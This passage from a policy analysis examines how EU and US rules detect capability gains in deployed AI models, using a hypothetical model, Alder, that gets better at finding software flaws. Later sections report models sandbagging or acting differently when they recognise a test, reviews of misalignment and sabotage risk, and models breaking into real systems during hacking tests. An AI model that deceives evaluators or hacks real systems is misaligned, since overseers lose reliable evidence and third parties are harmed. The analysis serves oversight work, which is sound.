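Real models show the same drift. The developer of Inflection-2, a language model from 2023, reported training it with 10^25 FLOP, exactly at the threshold. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025, were probably below the threshold because they are small. Yet few people would choose Inflection-2 over o4-mini for a hard mathematics problem. Extra compute can also improve a model less than expected. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect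 that it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then match one trained with 4 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Post-training used to take little compute. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of.

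Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning barely changes the total, scaling laws describe pre-training alone, and nobody can sensibly recalculate the total each time a customer fine-tunes a model. The first reason is weaker now, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero post-training run added about a fifth to the total. But counting post-training compute, as the EU does, only partly solves the problem, because it doesn't measure how much the model improved.

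Using more compute at inference does not add to a model's training-compute total. Ansari suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when a model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer and make repeated attempts. That hundredfold reduction is probably too large to expect in general, since Ruiloba Portilla found that extra tokens make up for less training only up to a point. Still, long attempts are becoming easier to run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

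Defenders of thresholds accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but they argue that Hooker misdescribes the purpose of existing thresholds. A threshold is supposed to select models for closer examination, which is then supposed to find the danger. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and the regulator can then relax the requirements.

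This defence works for models above the threshold but not for those below it, which never get the closer examination. In a first filter, misses do much more harm than false alarms. The defence therefore depends on regulators having another way to identify a strong model trained with little compute. Heim and Koessler suggest combining the threshold with capability tests or the number of users, but only later in a model's life, since both are hard to measure before release.

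### How the EU threshold works

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches the most advanced models. Regulators presume that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A model also belongs to the class if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

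According to the European Commission, a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly before any training has taken place. If it is below, the developer must track actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has crossed or will cross the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it.

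The threshold applies to cumulative compute. In the Commission's view, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, and everything the same developer does to it afterwards, before or after launch, belongs to the same model. The count therefore continues whether the developer releases a retrained model under a new name or keeps the old one. This is an advantage over a rule triggered by products, because the developer can't avoid the threshold by choosing how to package an improvement.

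A developer could dispute part of this reading, because Recital 111 of the Act mentions computation intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", which might seem to exclude training after launch. The Commission's instruction to track compute throughout the model's life suggests otherwise, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The developer of a model above the compute threshold can also argue that the model does not belong in the class. The developer has to supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

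This last requirement can catch a capability gain directly. Suppose a developer wins an exemption partly because its model scores poorly on hacking tests, and further training then doubles the score. The developer would probably have to report the change, even if the training took little compute. A developer whose model had always been just below 10^25 would not have to report such a change, even if its model improved by the same amount.

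### Defined by capability, reported by compute

That difference arises because the law defines the class by capability, but for now only compute can trigger a developer's duty to notify, as the Commission acknowledges in two footnotes to its guidelines. A company must notify the Commission when its model's total compute reaches 10^25, or when it modifies another company's systemic-risk model with enough compute to count as the new provider. Any further trigger would require a delegated act, a supplementary measure that the law empowers the Commission to adopt.

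A developer could therefore train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the most advanced models in the world. The model would immediately belong to the systemic-risk class, and the developer would have to assess and reduce its risks but would not have to tell the Commission that the model existed.

The developer might not realise that its model belonged to the class. Article 51 refers to "indicators and benchmarks" for evaluating capabilities, but leaves it to the Commission to specify them. The guidelines also don't settle whether a model can qualify through one outstanding ability, such as hacking, or has to match the best models more broadly. The Commission expects the level of "high-impact capabilities" to rise as the best models improve, so an ability that would have qualified a model in 2024 may not do so in 2026, even if a criminal could do just as much damage with it.

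Designation is supposed to cover strong models that the compute line misses. The Commission can place a model in the class on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise on enforcement. The developer's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. The panel is active. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that its chair and vice-chair attended meetings with the EU's other AI advisory bodies in November. But somebody has to notice the model first. The panel could retest Alder and find that it had become better at hacking, but it would need a reason to choose Alder over hundreds of other models.

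A delegated act could narrow the gap by requiring developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches a certain score. This did not seem to be a priority in early 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and "systemic-risk criteria" among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether this meant waiting beyond 2026 for the criteria.

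The official text dated 27 July 2026, which incorporates the Digital Omnibus, still set the threshold at 10^25. As of early December, no delegated act was known to have changed the threshold or added benchmarks, and the Commission did not appear to have announced a designation.

### Which computation counts

The annex to the Commission's guidelines tells developers to count, as a general rule, all the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating training data that isn't public. If a developer has a model write 100 sample solutions and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. If it builds a new model by merging the weights of older ones, it must include the computation used to train those models.

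Developers can leave out:

- testing a model, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- research whose only contribution is what people learn from it, such as failed experiments;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
- training the parent model used in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs.

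The exclusion for distillation could matter most. Suppose a company uses a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP to generate training data for a much smaller one. The company has to count the computation used to generate the data, if it keeps the data private, and to train the smaller model on it, but not the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model. The smaller model can therefore acquire some of the larger model's ability while its own total stays far below the threshold.

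For the EU, the annex only partly supports Ansari's claim that the EU, US and UK thresholds all leave out inference. The claim is right about a model in use, because the training total doesn't change when a customer raises the token budget or a developer offers larger budgets to everyone. But the EU does count the inference a model performs when it writes sample solutions for its own training. The general rule also seems to cover the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, although the annex doesn't mention them by name.

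EU officials can also take some account of the tools a model uses. The Commission advises developers who contest a classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use. That information could help officials judge a model that is already above the compute threshold, but the developer of a model below the threshold doesn't have to notify anyone when its tools improve.

### Alder approaches the line

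Alder's developer might have used 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the January launch. The spring training on programming exercises adds 1.5 × 10^24, for a total of 9.5 × 10^24. The model is now much better at finding software flaws, but its training compute is still below 10^25 FLOP, so the developer has nothing to report. Unless Alder has caught up with the most advanced models, it stays outside the systemic-risk class.

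In the autumn, the developer decides to make Alder more polite and improve its Portuguese. This takes another 1 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Regulators now presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the planned training will cross the threshold, although it had no such duty when the model got better at hacking.

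That may still be useful, because the developer now has to assess the model's systemic risks, and a serious assessment should reveal what the model learned in the spring. But the notice comes months late, and only because the developer happened to train the model again. If the developer had been satisfied with how Alder behaved, the total would have stayed at 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold.

The calculation is also less exact than it looks. The Commission allows an estimate to be off by 30 percent because compute is hard to predict before training ends. If the developer reports 9.5 × 10^24 in the spring, the true figure could be from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 12.4 × 10^24. The autumn training uses less compute than that margin of error. A developer close to the threshold could make a series of defensible assumptions and report an estimate below it.

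Outsiders would struggle to disprove what a developer reports about its training compute. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are accurate enough to distinguish GPT-4 from a small research model, but not 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP from 10.5 × 10^24. Chip rental records would be much better evidence. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what developers report, including their use of compute. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, they worried that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

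### When another company does the training

Developers often publish a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it, so someone else may do the later training. The Commission says a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if its generality, capabilities or systemic risk change significantly. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

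The criterion is a fraction because training a larger model on the same material takes more computation, so a fixed amount would treat small and large models differently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have used a fixed amount of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuning. The Commission also wanted the criterion to leave out most companies that build on existing models, and it concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third.

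Suppose a company takes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it for another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly on breaking into computers. The extra training uses more than three times the computation behind Alder's improvement in the spring, but only a sixth of the computation used to train the original model. That is below the one-third threshold, here 10^25 FLOP, so the company does not become the provider under this criterion. It therefore has no duty to notify the Commission or assess the systemic risk of the modified model. The original developer must continue to assess its own model, but it may know nothing about the other company's work.

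The result changes if the company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't estimate it. The Commission then replaces the criterion with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, because the original is a systemic-risk model. The company uses more than that (5 × 10^24), so it becomes the provider and must notify the Commission. Whether the same training is covered can therefore depend on what the original developer has disclosed.

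Something similar can happen with Alder. The table below gives all amounts in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.

| Who does the later training | Original | Added | Total | Must that company notify the Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's developer, in spring | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 | No |
| Alder's developer, in spring and autumn | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | Yes, the total is above 10 |
| Another company, starting from Alder's January model | 8 | 2.5 | 10.5 | No, a third of the original is about 2.7 |
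| Another company, starting from the larger model | 30 | 5 | 35 | No, a third of the original is 10 |
| The same company, if it can't know or estimate the original amount | Unknown | 5 | Unknown | Yes, the fallback line is about 3.3 |

In the second and third rows, the same model receives the same training and reaches the same total compute. Alder's developer has to notify the Commission if it does the training itself. If an outside company does it, that company falls below the one-third threshold, and Alder's developer doesn't have to count training that others did on their own account.

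The known gains from post-training suggest that the one-third threshold is too high. The reasoning training behind o1 and R1-Zero brought very large improvements in mathematics, yet it appears to have stayed well below that threshold for both models. An outside company that had done either round of training would not have become the provider under the criterion.

The Commission could still decide that a modification below one third was significant because of what the model had learned. The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines call for judging in each case whether the change is significant. But officials would first have to find out about the modification, and a company that had relied on the published fraction could reasonably object.

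### How many models are above the line

In mid-2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and could not rule out another 22. The total has surely grown since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to cross that threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028.

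Far fewer models exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first in its data. It forecast about 30 by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures cover notable models with their own new pre-training run, so DeepSeek's R1 and the model it was built from count as one, much as they would under the Commission's view of a model's life.

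The EU may not have enough people to examine so many models closely. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff in July. At that size, it would have three to eight or nine models per person by the end of 2028. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and some will persuade the Commission to exempt their models, but a threshold that selects 300 models does not help much if the team can examine only a few in depth.

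This is one argument for raising the threshold, and Bertuzzi reports that experts and EU governments have urged the Commission to update it. Heim and Koessler point out that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should go up or down. It could go up because there are more models and evidence that many of them are fairly harmless, or down because better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute each year. They think "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would track risk more closely, but it is much harder to measure.

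Moving the threshold can't solve both problems at once. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would give the 36 officials a much more manageable list, headed by models that probably deserve their attention, but Alder's developer wouldn't have to report anything until the model's total training compute had grown almost tenfold. A threshold of 10^24 would have required the developer to notify the Commission before the January launch, but the developers of a great many weaker models would have had to do the same.

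## Once a model is covered, must its developer look for later gains?

Alder entered the EU's systemic-risk class in the autumn, when its total training compute passed 10^25 FLOP. Article 55 of the AI Act now requires its developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties continue after the first assessment, so a later gain in hacking ability should be detected even if Alder keeps its name and purpose, but this depends largely on tests that the developer chooses, runs and interprets.

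### One model from pre-training to retirement

The European Commission counts a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, so an update does not create a new model. The developer must still keep the existing documentation up to date and continuously assess the model's systemic risks. The Commission's guidelines allow developers to combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

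The same principle may favour older models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the rules, and the Commission applies this grace period to a model's whole lifecycle. Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 and has retrained it every few months since. Because the retrained versions are legally the same model, the company can argue that none of them has to comply until August 2027. A competitor that launched an equally capable model in September 2025 had to comply from the start.

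### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act doesn't specify how often a developer must test a model, or how large a change matters. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in some of the detail. Its Safety and Security chapter, drafted by working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, applies only to models in the systemic-risk class. A company that signs must write a "Framework" that describes its general method for managing risk, and a "Model Report" that explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable.

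Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The entry on cyberattacks mentions automated vulnerability discovery, which is what Alder learned to do. The Code therefore addresses the kind of capability Alder gained, whereas the Chinese standard's questions are about content.

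Measure 1.2 requires developers to run "lighter-touch" evaluations between launches, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. Developers can define these points by, for example, time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. The Code attaches no number to any of these, so each developer chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its Framework. The lighter-touch tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

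If the light tests or other evidence suggest a problem, the developer must look more closely or repeat the full assessment. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

Measure 3.5 requires a developer to monitor its model for as long as the model is on the market. The developer might collect users' reports, pay people who find faults, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. It must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, and to a matching version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An outside evaluator could therefore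 find an ability the developer missed, including one that appears only when the model has better tools.

Under Measure 4.1, developers must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four risks, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also leave a safety margin for several kinds of uncertainty, such as weak elicitation and "capability improvements after the time of assessment". The Code gives no formula for the margin. AISI's hacking results suggest that it may need to be large, because a bigger token budget alone raised the estimated time horizon of the most capable models from about 2 hours to about 14. If a developer set a level at 8 hours and tested such a model with the smaller budget, the model would seem far below that level when it was already well above it.

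### When a developer must update its report

Measure 7.6 is the closest thing in EU law or guidance to a trigger for capability gains. A developer must update its Model Report and repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. Examples include a material change in capabilities through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute, as well as new integrations, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. Together, these cover every way an existing model can improve, as well as the late discovery of something it could already do.

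The deadlines depend on the reason for the update.

| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The developer notifies the Commission that the model is in the class | Approve the Framework | Within four weeks, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market |
| The model goes on the market | Full assessment and Model Report | Before release |
| A deliberate change undermines the safety case | New full assessment and updated report | Before the changed model goes on the market |
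| Something else undermines the safety case | New full assessment and updated report | "Within a reasonable amount of time" after the developer learns of it |
| No event, but the model is among the developer's most capable on the market | Updated report | At least every six months |
| The developer approves an updated report | Give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models | Within five business days |
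| No event | Review the Framework | At least every 12 months |

A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit a Model Report or an update up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately provide an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable.

A developer can skip the six-monthly update in three cases: the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed; a more capable model will reach the market in less than a month; or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one for every risk the developer has identified.

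Appendix 2 sets the conditions for that last exception. The developer first needs a "safe reference model" that it knows well and has no reason to think unsafe. This can be a model that has passed a full assessment and whose report the AI Office has received, or any model that was on the market before the chapter's publication. The newer model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the newer model to cause harm.
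- The newer model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- No other known difference between the models is likely to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies is also exempt from the requirements for independent testing before release and outside access afterwards. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

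The exemption makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already tested thoroughly. But minor gains could add up. Suppose version B finds one more software flaw than version A, and version C finds one more than B. The developer could assess B in full, treat it as the new reference model and compare C only with B. The appendix requires a wide enough margin for uncertainty, but doesn't explicitly require comparison with the original model. Another weakness is that models from before the Code can serve as references without having passed its full assessment.

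### Alder's second spring

Suppose Alder's developer signs the Code and completes a full assessment on 1 October. It decides to run light tests whenever total training compute grows by 10 percent or six months have passed. In February, it trains Alder further on programming, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP. This adds only about 5 percent to the total, so the developer releases the update on 15 February without testing it. On 1 April, the six-monthly test shows that Alder now finds eighteen of twenty planted flaws, up from fourteen.

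The developer has to decide whether this undermines its safety case. If it does, a new full assessment might take four weeks, and the developer would then have another week to submit the report. The AI Office would learn of the gain in early May, nearly three months after the update.

The Code is meant to prevent that delay by requiring a full assessment before a developer releases a deliberate change that undermines the safety case. The developer could argue that it had no reason for concern in February. The AI Office could reply that a second round of programming lessons was reason enough, or that a sensible company would have run a light test before every release. The second argument is strong because such a test would have caught the gain before any customer had it. But the Code requires only "appropriate" trigger points, so they might disagree about whether the developer had broken any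 commitment.

### Who signed, and what the AI Office can enforce

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to comply with the Act. The Commission's guidelines ask such a company to show how its own measures meet the legal duties, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and warn that the company may receive more requests for information and access. If a company has signed, officials will focus on whether it follows the Code. Signing does not prove compliance with the Act, but the Commission may take it into account when setting a fine.

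The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require safeguards, and restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if talking isn't enough. These dialogues may help improve a developer's tests, since the two sides can discuss technical details before anyone has broken a rule. But because they are private, outsiders can't easily judge the results. A developer could agree to test every update, or persuade officials that two tests a year were enough, without the public learning of either.

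Officials can also get information from people other than the developer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, and a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. An engineer who saw Alder's new score could report it. A customer whose software suddenly became much better at finding flaws could also complain, but customers rarely do so when a product improves.

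### How companies' own rules have changed

Before the Code, large developers had written capability thresholds into their safety policies. Early versions also gave numbers for when to test again, and several measured progress in effective compute.

| Company | Earlier rule for new tests | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024: after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation | 2026: a risk report every three to six months |
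| OpenAI | December 2023: whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | April 2025: for new frontier models, and for updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in capability |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: aim to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress | February 2025: test the most powerful models "regularly", along with any that suggest an exceptional gain |

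These policies have moved from fixed amounts of computing power to a calendar or the company's judgement. This has some advantages, because a small amount of post-training can now produce a large gain. Alder's February update might not have reached any of the old compute multiples, but the three- and six-month limits would still have applied. However, an outsider can check whether a company has missed a six-month deadline much more easily than whether it tests "regularly". OpenAI's wording has another problem, because a company usually has to test an update to discover that its gains were unexpectedly significant.

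The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos.

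The reply is reasonable for the timing of tests, where a fixed number can quickly become outdated, but less convincing for the consequences. A company under commercial pressure can use flexibility to release a model it would have held back under its old policy, and the Code only partly replaces the lost commitment. Measure 4.2 bars signatories from proceeding if the systemic risks are unacceptable, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

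In at least one recent case, a company's threshold caught a gain before a product appeared. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Internal tests had found significant progress in programming and hacking, which put the model over the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's April 2025 policy requires safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release.

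OpenAI found the gain without a launch, a complaint or a regulator to prompt it. The company also decided how to respond, and Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that Astra remained on track for a wide release. A wide release isn't necessarily a failure, since safeguards can make a dangerous ability safer to release. But finding the gain and responding to it depended on the company running the right test and then acting on an inconvenient result.

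### Tests that may miss a gain

A developer can meet every deadline and still underestimate its model. To guard against this in full assessments, the Code's Appendix 3 requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation, including by adjusting token budgets, scaffolding and tools. They must try at least as hard as the likely attackers would, and must reduce the chance that a model deliberately performs badly. The Code suggests that evaluators usually need at least 20 business days.

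The light tests have no such requirements, although they help the developer decide whether a full assessment is necessary. This matters most for gains that appear only when a model works for longer, like those McFadyen and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4. An automatic test with a small budget could show no change after an update, even if the new version did much better on long tasks. The developer would then see no reason to run the full assessment that might have revealed the gain.

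Thorough testers also run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, METR tried Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on what the model could do, but it couldn't establish one. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved, and METR concluded that it would need harder tasks to set a limit by testing alone. The results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, and METR still thought that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

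This is a particular problem for capability thresholds. If a model gets 19 out of 20 on a test, its successor can gain at most one point, however much it improves. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure.

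A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In March 2026, METR raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act against its developer's wishes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have that evidence.

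In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross its higher threshold for biological risk, which concerns novel weapons, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. A developer can see a model approaching a threshold and prepare if its abilities grow steadily, but the last test before a sudden jump may give no useful warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists sudden changes in capability as models grow, and hidden capabilities, among the limitations of its assessment.

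The objection is strongest against safety margins based on past progress. It is weaker against a rule that requires a thorough test before every release, because the test only has to detect an ability the model already has, not predict the jump. Even a test before release may come too late if employees have already been using the model inside the company.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports are the best public evidence of what happens when a developer assesses its models repeatedly. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within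 a defined scope, much as the Code allows a company to rely on a safe reference model.

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate for one kind of risk from "very low" to "low" after security incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The change didn't depend on a product launch, which is one reason to assess risk on a regular schedule.

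Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that assessment for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

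This makes later gains worrying. If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, further training could weaken the case for its safety even if all the safeguards stay in place. And if the methods might not detect a higher risk, a second report with the same conclusion would add little reassurance.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The review was about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, so it doesn't show how well Anthropic measures a model's hacking or biological skills.

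A review in November addressed capability more directly. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is progress twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. In August, the company concluded that it had not reached this level, but with less confidence than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

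METR had much better access this time, including a private version of the report and other internal data, but readers did not. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, especially if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking which side read the evidence correctly. METR added that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

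Outside evaluators sometimes depend heavily on the developer for evidence. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR ran few tests of its own and had access to the model for 10 business days, half the period the Code suggests. It called the assessment preliminary and didn't present it as an evaluation under the Code. Still, an evaluator who mostly reads a company's results can find mistakes in the company's reasoning more easily than an ability the company failed to measure.

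Outside scrutiny can also help a company find its own mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some records. Staff identified them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved. In this case, that took about seven months.

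Developers can fairly reply that their reports expose them to criticism that quieter companies avoid. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources, which few companies would be eager to publicise. METR also supports regular assessments of a whole company, which it considers much more promising for misalignment risk than assessing one model at its public release. The disagreement is mostly about whether the reports' evidence is good enough.

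Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people are calling for audits that the science can't yet support. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could verify or disprove. Hacking is easier to measure, because a tester can see whether an attack worked. The EU might therefore begin with common tests for hacking before there is agreement on how to measure every other risk.

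### Missing duties and weak measurements

A gain can stay hidden for two reasons. During Alder's first spring, the EU's systemic-risk rules didn't require anyone to look for gains, because the model's total training compute was still below 10^25 FLOP. In its second spring, the developer had to look, but the trigger points it had chosen allowed an untested release. Lowering the compute threshold would have helped only in the first case.

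Anthropic's record is almost entirely an example of the second kind of failure. The company assessed its models repeatedly, and its August report was 186 pages long, yet METR still doubted some of its methods and at least one of its judgements. Harder tests, longer access and more independent evidence might resolve those doubts, but another legal duty to assess risk would not.

The AI Office can obtain some of that evidence by demanding access to a model and evaluating it. With 36 staff in its evaluations unit this summer, it can't retest every update. It could start by comparing the trigger points in each signatory's Framework with the dates when the company changed its models. That would have shown that Alder's February release was untested, without anyone running a benchmark. Officials or independent evaluators would still have to test Alder on attacking software to find out how much it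 had improved.

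## What has prompted the United States to act: products, compute or capabilities?

A statute lets the EU's AI Office demand access to a model. No US federal statute does the same, so most of the detailed American rules come from state legislatures. They apply to particular products or decisions, or to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. In 2026 the federal government began to respond to what individual models could do. On 2 June President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for early access, and ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to withdraw two models for nineteen days.

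### Products and decisions

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

The statute defines a companion chatbot partly by ability, as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs". A general chatbot could therefore come under the law by getting better at meeting those needs, without a new product launch. But the law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, so Alder would probably stay outside it. Even if Alder were covered, its operator would have to watch for suicidal users but wouldn't have to check whether Alder had become skilled at breaking into software.

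Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 works much like the EU's Annex III. It covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Companies that use such a system must assess its impact every year, and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification". The 2024 text defines this as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

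That is clearer than the EU's definition of a substantial modification, but it covers only one kind of harm. An update that made a hiring tool less accurate for older applicants would probably count, but one that only made the underlying model better at hacking would not. In early 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird still listed the law as due to take effect on 30 June, after one postponement. Opposition from technology companies and the White House made that date uncertain.

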